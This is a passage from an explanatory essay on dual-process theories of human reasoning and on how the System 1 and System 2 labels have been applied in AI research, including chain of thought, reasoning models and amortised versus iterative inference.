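The third person might then work out the percentages, which strengthens "small tray" to 0.9 and weakens "large tray" to 0.4. Uncertainty falls to 0.5, so the person stops deliberating and chooses the small tray. Deliberation can also go wrong in this model, for instance if the person instead looks for reasons to prefer the large tray.

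The model explains the main findings well. The first person resembles the participants who gave in to a lure but were slightly less confident, and the second resembles those who answered correctly from the start. De Neys suggests that the strengths come mostly from practice. Adults have years of experience with fractions, so an answer that took effort in childhood may now come to them automatically.

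However, De Neys's own formula weakens the argument that a working switch requires giving up exclusivity. If only one intuition comes to mind, with a strength of 0.2, *U* is 0.8, which is enough to start deliberation without a competing intuition. In a theory that keeps exclusivity, a weak feeling of rightness could also start deliberation. That switch would be unreliable because a strong lure wouldn't trigger it, but people don't reliably notice strong lures either.

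The model also doesn't easily explain why people give up. In a commentary published with De Neys's article, Miroslav Sirota imagines someone with a hard maths problem and no intuition about the answer. Their uncertainty stays high, so under the formula they should keep thinking indefinitely. Sirota proposes that people also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of further thought, which can move the threshold. This would restore a role for motivation, which Stanovich assigns to the reflective mind.

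Stanovich and Toplak welcome the model as a correction to older work, but they argue that exclusivity was not a good reason to propose it because no recent dual-process theory of reasoning has relied heavily on that assumption. Their objection has merit, since Stanovich's continuum of mindware already ends with rules so automatic that there is nothing to override, and Evans and Stanovich had treated correct answers as only a correlate of Type 2 processing.

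But a theory can allow for correct intuitive answers and still treat them as unusual. Default-interventionist theorists usually explained correct answers to problems with lures by supposing that people had overridden the lure. The two-response results are evidence against that explanation, even if they don't challenge the definitions of Type 1 and Type 2 processing.

Burič's experiment also tested Stanovich's account of mindware. Participants solved problems without lures under a deadline and a memory load, and Burič used their first answers to measure how automatic the relevant rules had become. Under Stanovich's account, people with more automatic rules should detect conflicts more easily, but with one exception, the measures of conflict detection showed no such relation. More automatic rules correlated only weakly with better performance on the problems with lures (0.19 for logical arguments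 and 0.29 for base-rate problems). Burič suggests that people whose rules are fully automatic may feel no conflict, in which case detection would first improve with practice and then disappear.

### When thinking longer does not help

According to Beucler and De Neys, telling people to stop and think improves their answers only slightly. Paying them to be right doesn't help much either, even when the sums are large, and on some problems it makes their answers worse. These results suggest that a lack of deliberation isn't the only reason people fall for lures.

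Beucler and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Vain*, explain this with an *evidence accumulation* model. In models of this type, a person gathers noisy evidence for each of two answers and responds once the balance in favour of one is large enough. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + exp(−2*va*)),

where *v* is the average direction and strength of the evidence (positive if it favours the right answer) and *a* is how much evidence the person requires. A more cautious person has a higher *a* and thinks for longer. If *v* is 0.5, doubling *a* from 1 to 2 raises the chance of a correct answer from 73% to 88%. If *v* is −0.5, the same extra caution lowers it from 27% to 12%. Longer thinking makes the answer depend more on the evidence as the person sees it, which is no help if they see it wrongly.

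Beucler and colleagues gave 151 people base-rate problems with stereotypes of varying strength, measured using language models. Most participants gave stereotypes far too much weight compared with base rates. A single distorted signal accounted for their choices, their confidence and how long they took. It also led them to deliberate too little on the problems where deliberation would have helped most and too much where it wouldn't. For these problems, the study's model predicts that each increase in caution will improve accuracy less than the one before.

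They then checked this prediction against data from earlier experiments with a total of 2,428 participants. Among highly biased people, those who thought longer were not much more likely to correct a wrong first answer. Longer thinking mostly benefited people who were less biased to begin with. However, people presumably chose how long to think and may have thought longest about the problems they found hardest, which could hide some of the benefit. A large hidden benefit is unlikely, because instructions and payment had only small effects in studies where the researchers encouraged the extra thinking themselves.

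This makes it harder to treat deliberation as a separate process that corrects intuition. If the same distorted evidence drives both the first answer and the second thoughts, deliberation may sometimes just continue the process that produced the intuition. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, asked 128 people to decide either intuitively or deliberately. The instructions changed how long people took and how conscious the decision felt to them, but one model could account for both sets of decisions using the same kind of process.

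A one-process model fits less well when people have to carry out a procedure. To multiply 34 by 27, a person has to work out partial results, which they can't get by waiting for more evidence. In most of the problems in these experiments, people chose between two answers already on the screen. Such problems are much better suited to measuring how people choose between answers than how they construct one.

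## How the System 1 and System 2 vocabulary entered AI research

AI researchers mostly took the two systems from Kahneman's 2011 bestseller, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, rather than from the narrower definitions that Evans and Stanovich published two years later. Kahneman emphasised speed and effort, so the terms seem to fit almost any pairing of a fast computation that needs little computing power with a slower one that needs more. Over the past decade, researchers have applied them to some very different pairs.

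### Board games

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. Kahneman talked about the match at a private gathering the following January, as Leaf (2017) reported in *Why Daniel Kahneman Is Really Excited About AI*. He thought Go depends much more on intuition than chess does, and that AI was therefore mimicking the skills of System 1. This impressed him because he considered logic, which he assigned to System 2, much easier to program.

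Later that year, *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) compared System 1 to a neural network that picks a move in a game without looking ahead, and System 2 to a *tree search*, which works through possible moves and replies. In their method, the search finds better moves for the network to learn from, and the network steers the search towards promising moves.

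By this criterion, Kahneman's example was a mixture of System 1 and System 2, because AlphaGo also combined neural networks with a tree search. Kahneman classified a skill by how people exercise it, whereas Anthony and colleagues classified the parts of a program.

### Present and future deep learning

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (DL, the training of neural networks with many layers), gave a keynote lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019. His slides, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* (Bengio, 2019), labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL", so System 2 referred to capabilities that nobody had built yet.

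In the abstract, Bengio described System 1 tasks, such as perception, as ones humans do intuitively and unconsciously. System 2 tasks included reasoning, planning, understanding causes and *systematic generalisation*, which means recombining familiar concepts in ways that never occurred in the training data. One example on the slides was escaping from a car by smashing the window with a headrest. Most people have never seen anyone do this, but they know enough about headrests and glass to think of it.

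Bengio proposed having networks pay attention to a few things at a time. A conscious thought would be a small selection from a much larger unconscious state. The sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" mentions very little of what is in the room, yet it makes a reliable prediction. He wanted networks to gain the ability to recombine separate pieces of knowledge while still learning from data, without a return to hand-written rules. He counted trained search as partly a System 1 function, whereas Anthony and colleagues had treated search as the whole of System 2.

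Kahneman gave a similar assessment a month later in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Daniel Kahneman*. He said deep learning was more like a product of System 1 because it matched patterns and anticipated what would come next but couldn't reason or represent causes. Bengio's slides describe System 1 as non-linguistic, but Kahneman said it understands language and also produces speech, since people don't deliberately choose every word.

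This matters a great deal for a language model, though hardly at all for a program that recognises images. By Bengio's list, a system that works in language can't be purely System 1, but Kahneman's account of effortless speech describes a chatbot's fluency rather well.

In the same conversation, Fridman said that Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, believed pattern matching would eventually start to look like System 2 without any significant change of architecture. Bengio's abstract had called for new architectures and new training methods.

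### Neural networks and symbols

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, Booch, Fabiano and colleagues (2020) drew "a very loose parallel" between the two systems and the two main traditions in AI. They compared System 1 to machine learning, which builds rough models from data, and System 2 to symbolic AI, which applies logic, search and planning to explicit knowledge. They pointed out that even the comparison between System 1 and machine learning was incomplete, because human System 1 has a basic grasp of causes and some common sense, which machine learning at the time seemed to lack.

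Booch and colleagues mostly listed research questions in their paper, and in the best of these they did not assume that a machine should copy the mind. They asked whether the sequential nature of human System 2 was a flaw or an advantage, and whether a machine might do better to run several lines of reasoning in parallel. They also asked what should make a machine switch from one system to the other, and suggested that it might do so when System 1 finds no solution, when a mistake would be dangerous, or when somebody will want an explanation. De Neys raises the corresponding problem about people. The question about switching led to work on metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, in a paper with almost the same title, *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021).

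Kahneman seems to have had doubts about assigning symbols to System 2 alone. In December 2020 he gave a talk titled "System 1 is not non-symbolic" at *AI Debate 2* (2020), an online event. The title fits what he had told Fridman, since words are symbols and people produce most of them automatically. According to a blogger's account, *Thoughts on AI Debate 2* (gigasquid, 2020), Kahneman said that human System 1 includes much more than the AI version does, such as a model of the world.

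The division between networks and symbols has persisted anyway. At the same event, Luis Lamb, who works on systems that combine the two, said that combining them is in line with Kahneman's theory. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, also pairs learning with System 1 and symbolic planning with System 2. It finds at least a crude similarity between human and artificial thought.

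In *Foundation models are not the brain*, Trappenberg puts large language models in System 1 and structural causal models in System 2. A structural causal model represents what causes what, so it can predict the effect of an intervention. Trappenberg gives a hypothetical example in which anxiety causes cancer and people smoke only to relieve anxiety. Smokers would then get cancer more often, but giving up smoking wouldn't protect them. A system that had learned only the association between smoking and cancer could predict who would get cancer and still wrongly recommend quitting smoking to prevent it.

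Trappenberg thinks a language model is still using System 1 when it writes out its reasoning. Trappenberg thinks even reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are most likely reproducing memorised associations, but infers this from their architecture and doesn't test it.

### Chains of thought

In 2022 researchers found two simple ways to make existing language models work step by step. Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, while Takeshi Kojima and colleagues just told the model to think step by step. Kojima's group applied the terms System 1 and System 2 to tasks, much as Bengio had. They wrote that language models were already good at intuitive, single-step System 1 tasks but struggled with System 2 tasks that needed several steps. Neither method required a new architecture, which favours LeCun's expectation over Bengio's, at least for this kind of reasoning.

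Researchers soon began applying the terms to the models themselves rather than to tasks. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 report on an early version of GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft wrote that the model was impressive at fast thinking but lacked a slow-thinking component to oversee that thinking.

Shunyu Yao and colleagues tried to add such a component in *Tree of Thoughts*, also from 2023. In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) describe the method as letting a model explore several lines of reasoning, evaluate them, and look ahead or go back. Yao's group compared a model's token-by-token choices to System 1 and the added search to System 2, the same role Anthony and colleagues had given tree search. An ordinary chain of thought consists of a single run of token-by-token choices, so on this account it belongs with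 System 1, or at least falls short of System 2.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy brought the comparison to a general audience in November 2023 with a one-hour talk, *Intro to Large Language Models* (Karpathy, 2023). He said that language models at the time had only System 1. According to Seven Mental's notes, *System 1 vs System 2*, his reason was that a model uses about the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question. Karpathy wanted to be able to give ChatGPT a question and let it take half an hour to answer.

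The premise is right, but it doesn't quite follow that models had "only System 1". Users could already make a model use more tokens, and so more computation, by asking it to show its working. The main thing models lacked in 2023 was training to use the extra tokens well without prompting.

OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024 as a model that spends more time thinking before it responds. By 2025, researchers were using the two systems to organise the research literature. In *From System 1 to System 2*, a survey of reasoning models, Zhong-Zhi Li and colleagues wrote that ordinary language models are good at fast decisions but fall short of true System 2 thinking, while models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 closely mimic it. This matches the popular mapping, except that the survey contrasts two kinds of model rather than two ways of producing an answer.

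Kahneman probably never commented on this version of the analogy. Nič (2026), in *Kahneman a chatbot*, looked for his views on language models and found one interview, from May 2023, which was about consistency. Kahneman said that ChatGPT doesn't give exactly the same answer twice, though he thought its answers varied much less than human judgments do. He died in March 2024, six months before OpenAI presented o1.

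### Language models as System 2

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) reverses the popular mapping. He calls large language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text one token at a time, and he says a chain of thought makes them even more like System 2. He reserves System 1 for models that turn an input into a decision in one or a few forward passes, such as a spam filter or a program that ranks search results. He estimates that these specialised models take 10 to 70 milliseconds to make a decision, while a language model typically takes between half a second and five seconds to make the same decision.

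Roitman supports the contrast with a calculation. Suppose that a chatbot, asked repeatedly whether an email is spam, would say yes 70% of the time. Someone who wants to estimate that percentage by asking again and again needs up to

*N* = 0.96 / *ε*²

answers to get within *ε* of the true figure with 95% confidence. That means 97 answers for a margin of ten percentage points and 9,604 for a margin of one. A model built for the decision gives the probability in a single pass.

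The comparison is a little unfair to language models, because anyone who can see the next-token probabilities from the first forward pass can compare "yes" with "no" without querying the model twice. Roitman objects that a model can express the same decision in many words, and that adding up all their probabilities takes a lot of computation. But a user can restrict the answer to one word, and the model then decides in one pass, which is hard to distinguish from what Roitman calls System 1. Whether a model belongs to System 1 or System 2 would then depend on how somebody uses it.

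Roitman and Karpathy apply the System 1 and System 2 labels to different things, though they don't disagree about how language models work. Karpathy considers the single pass that produces each token, which is System 1 by his reasoning because its computation is fixed. Roitman counts all the passes behind an answer, and because their number increases with the answer's length, the whole series is System 2 by Roitman's reasoning.

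Other researchers now separate the systems by style of reasoning instead of the number of forward passes. Ziabari and colleagues wrote 2,000 questions with the help of GPT-4o, each with an intuitive answer that used a mental shortcut and an analytical answer that worked through the problem. They then adjusted the answers to similar lengths, averaging 82 tokens for the intuitive ones and 84 for the analytical ones. Even an intuitive answer of that length takes dozens of forward passes, so "System 1" here does not refer to speed.

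They trained copies of two small models to prefer one style or the other. With one training method, the analytical style raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a set of addition and subtraction problems from 82.5% to 89.9%, while the intuitive style lowered it to 80.8%. The intuitive style improved the same model's scores on common-sense questions by at most 2.4 percentage points. After training, however, the two styles of answer were no longer equal in length, and the extra computation in the longer analytical answers may explain part of the gap in arithmetic.

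In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) apply the labels to two actions of a research agent, a language model that looks things up online. They class writing a search query as System 2 and choosing which page to open as System 1. Their evidence is that writing queries took 1.65 to 2.95 times as many reasoning tokens as choosing pages. On a benchmark of 103 questions, one agent got 63.1% right with full reasoning, 57.3% when it wrote queries without reasoning, and 64.1% when it chose pages without reasoning. The differences from full reasoning are six questions and one question, so they are not very precise, though a second model showed much the same pattern.

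Zhong and colleagues used the result to make the agent up to 3.28 times faster. Their design combines a small model that reasons before it acts with a large one that skips the reasoning. They call the large model's draft "System 1", so the supposedly intuitive system is the larger of the two.

### Who mapped what to what

| Source | Year | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahneman, on AlphaGo | 2017 | Skill at Go | Logic |
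| Anthony and colleagues | 2017 | A network that picks moves without looking ahead | Tree search |
| Bengio | 2019 | Current deep learning | Future deep learning that can plan, reason and generalise systematically |
| Booch and colleagues | 2020 | Machine learning | Symbolic reasoning, search and planning |
| Kojima and colleagues | 2022 | Single-step tasks | Multi-step tasks |
| Bubeck and colleagues | 2023 | What GPT-4 could do | A missing component to oversee it |
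| Yao and colleagues | 2023 | Token-by-token choices | Search through lines of reasoning |
| Karpathy | 2023 | All current language models | A future ability to spend longer on a question |
| Li and colleagues | 2025 | Ordinary language models | Reasoning models |
| Ziabari and colleagues | 2025 | Answers that use a mental shortcut | Analytical answers of similar length |
| Trappenberg | Undated | Language models, including reasoning models | Structural causal models |
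| Zhong and colleagues | 2026 | Choosing a page to open | Writing a search query |
| Roitman | 2026 | Models that decide in one pass or a few | Models that generate text token by token |

Karpathy classifies an ordinary chatbot that answers without a chain of thought as System 1, while Roitman classifies it as System 2. Li and colleagues classify a reasoning model as System 2, while Trappenberg classifies it as System 1. Readers therefore need to know whose definition a writer is using to understand the claim that a model "has System 2".

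### Which uses depend on the psychology

Some of these disagreements are harmless because the writers use the terms for different purposes. The simplest use is as an *engineering label*, a memorable way to distinguish a component that needs little compute from one that needs more. Zhong and colleagues use the terms this way, as does Roitman, who calls them a "conceptual analogy" for sorting models by how they compute. If psychologists abandoned dual-process theory, the research agent would be just as fast and the spam filter would need just as little compute. The only risk is that the label carries unwanted associations. Ziabari and colleagues complain that most work on language models treats System 1 as a source of error and System 2 as superior, an assumption that Evans and Stanovich had already rejected for people.

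Bengio and Booch's group instead use the theory to set up a research programme. Booch and colleagues explicitly argue that if researchers find out what gives people abilities that AI lacks, they may be able to build the same causes into a machine. This argument depends on the psychology being right about those causes, because otherwise there is no particular reason to expect the machine to acquire the abilities. Once a system is built, however, researchers can test it without relying on the psychology. Anthony and colleagues, for example, based their method on the idea that people get better at games because analysis improves their intuition and better intuition guides their analysis. They tested the method by having programs play Hex, and the results would stand even if people learned in some entirely different way.

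The third use is a *claim about cognition*, that a machine's computation resembles a kind of human thinking closely enough that we can learn about one from findings about the other. Trappenberg makes such a claim in proposing language models as a reasonable model of the brain's System 1. So does anyone who argues that a language model will make human-like mistakes when it answers immediately, and correct them when it reasons, *because* answering immediately is intuition and reasoning is deliberation.

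Only this use depends on the psychology throughout. The argument about mistakes requires that people's errors come from intuition and their corrections from deliberation, but the two-response experiments have shown that many correct answers appear in people's first, intuitive responses. It also requires that the model share whatever property produces the pattern in people, and the fact that one computation is shorter than the other doesn't establish this.

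## Amortised and iterative inference as an account of fast and slow thinking

One can also distinguish fast thinking from slow by when a person or program does the work behind an answer. In *iterative inference*, the program works out each answer afresh after receiving the question, by repeated improvement or search. In *amortised inference*, most of the work happens earlier, during training, which produces a function that turns questions directly into answers and takes very little computation to use. The name comes from accounting, where to amortise a cost is to spread it out over time. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013), an early paper on the idea, describes doing computation upfront so that later answers come quickly.

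The terms "amortised inference" and "iterative inference" come from statistics and machine learning, so they can describe a language model without any analogy to the mind, though it is less obvious that they describe the mind itself.

### A square-root example

Suppose a program has to find square roots but has practised on only two numbers, 1 and 4. The straight line

guess = (*x* + 2) / 3

fits both perfectly, since it gives 1 for 1 and 2 for 4. To answer a new question, the program adds, divides and stops. This is amortised inference.

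Newton's method is iterative. It takes a guess *g* and replaces it with the average of *g* and *x*/*g*. If *g* is too large then *x*/*g* is too small, so the true root lies somewhere between them. Here is what happens when Newton's method starts from the line's guess:

| | *x* = 2 | *x* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from the line | 1.333 | 34 |
| After one step | 1.417 | 18.47 |
| After two steps | 1.4142 | 11.94 |
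| After three steps | 1.4142 | 10.16 |
| After four steps | 1.4142 | 10.001 |
| True square root | 1.4142 | 10 |

The line takes the same two operations for every number. Its error is at most a twelfth between 1 and 4, but it is far off at 100, and nothing in the calculation shows this. Newton's method takes more steps when the first guess is worse, but it works for any positive number, whether or not it was practised.

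The slow method also benefits from the fast one, even when the fast method's guess is too inaccurate to use as an answer. Newton's method took four steps when it started from the guess of 34, but it needs six to get as close when it starts from 100.

More practice helps only up to a point. If 100 came up often, the program could switch to the line that is exact at 1 and 100, which is (*x* + 10)/11, but it would then estimate the square root of 4 as 1.27. A line has only two adjustable numbers, so a better fit in one place means a worse fit somewhere else. A large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers and can fit far more cases at once, though not all of them.

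### The amortisation gap

Researchers use a quantity from Bayesian statistics to measure how much accuracy is lost by amortising. Let *x* be an observation, such as a smudged handwritten digit, and *z* its hidden cause, the digit the writer meant. A model of handwriting gives each pair a joint probability, *p*(*x*, *z*). Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.03 that the writer meant a 1 and produced this smudge, 0.01 for a 7, and zero for every other digit. The total probability of the smudge, *p*(*x*), is then 0.04, so the correct probabilities given the smudge are 75% for a 1 and 25% for a 7.

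That sum is easy with two possible causes and impossible with astronomically many. A program can instead propose a probability distribution over the causes, *q*(*z*), and score it with the *evidence lower bound*:

*L*(*q*, *x*) = the average, over causes *z* drawn from *q*, of log *p*(*x*, *z*) − log *q*(*z*).

The first term is higher when the proposal favours causes that would explain the observation, and the second is higher when it spreads probability more evenly across the causes. The score can't exceed log *p*(*x*), so it is called a lower bound, and it reaches that value only when *q* is the correct conclusion. In this example, log *p*(*x*) is the natural logarithm of 0.04, about −3.22, and the 75–25 split reaches it exactly.

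Both kinds of inference are methods for making *L* large. *λ* stands for the numbers that specify *q*. In this example, *λ* is just the probability of a 1.

- Iterative inference takes each *x* separately and searches for *λ*⋆, the value of *λ* that gives the highest *L* for that *x*.
- Amortised inference trains a function *f* with adjustable weights *φ* and answers *λ* = *f*(*x*; *φ*). Training looks for one set of weights that gives the highest total *L* over all the training examples.

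The *amortisation gap* is the difference in the bound:

*L*(*λ*⋆, *x*) − *L*(*f*(*x*; *φ*), *x*).

The gap can't be negative, because *λ*⋆ is by definition the best choice for that *x*. If the trained function gives 95% for a 1, the score is −3.36 and the gap is 0.14. Both are in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms.

In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) studied networks that learn to generate images from hidden codes. A second network guesses the code behind each image, and the researchers measured the gap between its guesses and the best ones they could find by optimising for each image separately. The gap averaged 1.34 nats for handwritten digits, 4.22 for small pictures of clothing and 37.47 for simplified photographs, though one would expect a larger number for the photographs because they contain more data. The networks had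 trained on all of these images, so amortised answers can be poor even for familiar inputs if one function has to serve too many of them. A larger guessing network reduced the gap for clothing to 3.09.

Cremer and colleagues also measured an *approximation gap*, the shortfall that remains after the search has found the best available *q*. This gap exists because *q* usually comes from a restricted family of distributions, which may not include the correct one. For the photographs it was 14.75 nats. Further iteration can close the amortisation gap but not this one. Similarly, when people think for longer without doing any better, one possible reason is that they are searching among options that don't include the right answer.

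### Evidence that people reuse earlier work

If people amortise inference, their earlier answers should influence later ones. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested this with a puzzle about bribed military officers. Officers defect with probability 0.7 if their superior defects and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal, and the general defects with probability 0.5. In an easier question, participants used the loyalties of two soldiers to infer their commander's. In a harder question, they also knew the loyalty of a second commander and had to infer the general's.

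Suppose both soldiers have defected. The chance that their commander has defected too is 84%. If the second commander has also defected, the chance that the general has defected is 80%. Someone who wrongly estimated 60% for the first commander and reused that estimate would get 73% for the general. An error on the easier question, about the commander, should therefore carry over to the harder question, about the general, if the easier one came first.

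Answering the easier question first had a modest effect on answers to the harder one. Among the 73 people who saw the easier question first, answers to the harder question correlated at 0.28 with those Gershman and Goodman predicted from people's earlier responses. Among the 73 who saw the harder question first, the correlation was −0.11, indistinguishable from zero. A control question with the same structure but no earlier answer to build on showed no correlation in either order. In a second experiment, people also sped up more on the harder question when the easier one came first.

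A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only 8% of the variation. Remembering one answer for a few minutes is also much simpler than learning a general function over years, so this is good evidence of reuse but only indirect evidence of amortisation in the neural-network sense.

People also carry over their mistakes from one question to the next. *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2017) reports a study in which 84 participants were told that a photograph contained a table and asked how likely it was to contain another object beginning with C. Mentioning unlikely examples (a cannon, a cow, a canoe) lowered their estimates, perhaps because it led them to search among unlikely objects. Everyone then estimated the chance of an object beginning with C or R, this time without examples, and those who had been given the unlikely examples earlier again gave lower estimates.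 Likely examples, such as a chair, raised the first estimate but had no reliable effect on the second. A follow-up experiment, in which people had to remember digits during one of the questions, suggested that they reuse the estimate itself rather than the objects they had thought of.

Years of practice could also leave a person with a fast function that is systematically wrong. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) write in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* that a 2020 model by Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman reproduces human biases in probabilistic reasoning. On this account, people make errors about base rates because they amortise with limited capacity, as with the straight line.

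The problem about 995 nurses and 5 doctors shows how this might work. The base rate favours a nurse by 199 to 1. If Paul's description fits doctors 20 times as often as nurses, the correct odds are 199 to 20, or about 10 to 1, that Paul is a nurse. But suppose someone has learned from experience a function that gives the base rate only half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale. The base rate then counts as √199, or about 14 to 1, and the odds become 20 to 14 that Paul is a doctor. This person still uses the base rate, and may not feel much conflict. If the account is right, people whose work regularly involves extreme base rates should make the error less often.

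But amortised answers needn't be crude. Binz and colleagues trained a network to predict an insect's length from the lengths of others of the same newly discovered species. If species average 10 cm and three specimens measure 16, 12 and 15 cm, Bayes' rule predicts 13.8 cm for the next one. The trained network's predictions closely resembled those of Bayes' rule, without any change to its weights for the new species. A fixed function can therefore use new evidence sensibly rather than just look up stored answers.

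### How training turns slow computation into fast answers

The square-root program could improve its line by fitting it to answers from Newton's method. The *expert iteration* of Anthony and colleagues applies the same plan to the board game Hex:

1. A neural network plays against itself, which supplies a stock of positions.
2. A tree search looks ahead from each position and chooses a move.
3. Training adjusts the network until it predicts the search's choices well.
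4. The improved network guides the next round of search, which now finds better moves, and the cycle repeats.

After training on the choices of an unguided search that simulated 10,000 continuations per move, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking ahead. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the unguided search in 97% of games. The guided search ran at half the speed, but better intuition improved play here far more than doubling the deliberation, since the unguided search with twice as many simulations had a win rate of only 56%.

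DeepMind (2017) used a similar loop to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. For each position, the search produces a probability *π* for every move, and the network produces its own probability *p* without searching. Training reduces

−∑ *π* log *p*,

where the sum runs over all the moves. For a given *π*, this quantity is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search.

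The final version trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then rated the network with and without search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games. Without search, the network played its most probable move and scored 3,055, close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that had used search to beat the European champion. With five seconds of search per move, the same network scored 5,185.

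After 29 million games, the network had learned enough from the search to play very strong Go in a single pass, but the search still added 2,130 Elo points. Go has too many positions for any learned function to cover, and better guesses from the network also improve the search. Training reduces the need for slow computation in positions like those it has covered, but slow computation remains useful.

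In language models, the equivalent is to *distil* a chain of thought into direct answers. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions with the help of intermediate text. They kept the questions on which its repeated attempts tended to agree, discarded the intermediate text, and trained the same model to give the agreed answers directly.

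| Task | Direct answers | With intermediate text | Direct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Following a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| School maths problems | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

In the first task, the student did far better than its teacher. Some of the improvement came from ordinary training on the task, since training the model on its own filtered direct answers, with no intermediate text at any stage, had already raised its score to 69.5%. The coin task is a clearer case of slow computation becoming fast. On the maths problems the method failed completely, even though the training set had 7,461 questions and more than half of its answers were correct.

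Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, got better results on the same set of maths problems with a gentler method. They made two copies of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. The teacher receives the problem and part or all of a finished chain of thought, while the student receives only the problem. The student writes its own response and learns to give each next token the probability that the teacher would. When the teacher received the whole chain, the student used an eighth as many tokens as the original model and reached about 92% accuracy, against the original's 94%.

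This falls somewhat short of what Yu's group wanted, because the student still wrote a solution of nearly 300 tokens, and before this training it had already scored 86% with about 260. The same training did remove nearly all of the working on another task, in which the model had to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. Its responses shrank to about 70 tokens, but its accuracy fell to 12%, compared with 92% for the original reasoning model. Students that had to absorb only 30% to 70% of the chain did much better, beating the original model by four or five percentage points while writing considerably less.

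Kalwar and colleagues also trained the model in the ordinary way, on problems and finished colourings without any working. It got 88.7% right on networks like those in its training set, but only 11.4% and 26.2% on two sets of harder ones. The original reasoning model also did worse on the harder sets, but still got 45% and 62%. Much the same happened with the straight line at *x* = 100. A function that has learned the answers in one region can look as good as a method there, but do worse on questions from outside it.

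### Whether a chain of thought is iterative inference

In language models, a direct answer most naturally counts as amortised inference and a chain of thought as iterative inference. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses the distinction this way, describing a short correct answer as a cached approximation and computation done when the question is asked as un-amortised. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) similarly defines amortisation as learning System 1 shortcuts that approximate the results of System 2 reasoning.

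An experiment on counting supports part of this reading. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. In the standard version, one letter appeared about 22 times and the other about 18. A running tally would solve the problem, but the models' direct answers were on average little or no better than an even guess, and they depended too heavily on the last few letters. With a chain of thought, the models performed better and every letter had nearly equal influence. In the chains the researchers inspected, the models usually went back over the letters and wrote out counts. They used more reasoning tokens when there were more letters, and they repeated this reasoning on every trial.

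Xue and colleagues contrast this with people and animals, who make such elementary computations automatic. They also let the models play ten games in a row with feedback, and the direct answers got worse while the models grew more confident. But feedback within a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so this result is only weak evidence about whether training could amortise counting. Yu's coin task, which also requires tracking a changing state, suggests that training can amortise at least some computations of this kind.

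The simple reading does not fit the individual steps of a chain, because each step is itself an amortised guess about what should come next. When a model multiplies 34 by 27 and writes that 34 times 20 is 680, it gets "680" from the same trained function that produces its direct answers. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out that Qwen3 has a built-in switch between reasoning and non-reasoning modes, so one model can produce both kinds of response. The chain as a whole is iterative because later steps can use the results of earlier ones.

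A chain is also less reliable than Newton's method, which guarantees that after the first step, each new guess is at least as close to the true root as the one before. A language model has learned its steps from examples and rewards, and it normally has no formula like *L* for checking whether its latest line of working is an improvement, so it can write a wrong number and build on it for the next 300 tokens.

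Reinforcement learning also amortises the choice of steps. Training makes some steps likely in some situations, such as splitting up a product, trying a special case or going back to check a total, so a reasoning model doesn't search for the best next step each time. Its habit of checking is amortised, like an accountant's suspicion of round totals, even though the check itself takes many tokens.

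Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, offer a more useful classification of learning systems. Training can amortise the starting point of a computation, the rule for updating it, or the whole route from data to prediction. A direct answer from a language model amortises the whole route. A chain of thought amortises the update rule, which the model applies afresh to each question. The difference is therefore a matter of degree and depends on the level of description. The multiplication is iterative as a whole, but a single step such as "34 times 20 is 680" is amortised. Within the pass that produces each token, successive layers revise the same lists of numbers, so the computation at that level is arguably iterative again.

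### What the account captures and what it leaves out

This makes the account a poor way to sort language models into System 1 and System 2, but it explains several things that those labels don't. The quality of a fast answer depends on how well earlier experience has covered the question, so the account can explain an expert's instant correct judgment without an extra assumption. It can explain the correct first answers in the two-response experiments the same way, if adults have had enough practice with proportions and simple arguments. It also explains the lure of the wrong answer in the bat-and-ball problem, because subtracting is usually right when a problem gives a total and what looks like one of its parts.

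On this account, slow thinking can also go wrong for reasons other than a lack of effort. Many iterative methods improve a guess by small changes and stop when no small change helps. If they start from a poor guess, they can settle on an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best. Stanovich's serial associative cognition looks rather like this, since the person works carefully from the easiest model to build and never tries a different one.

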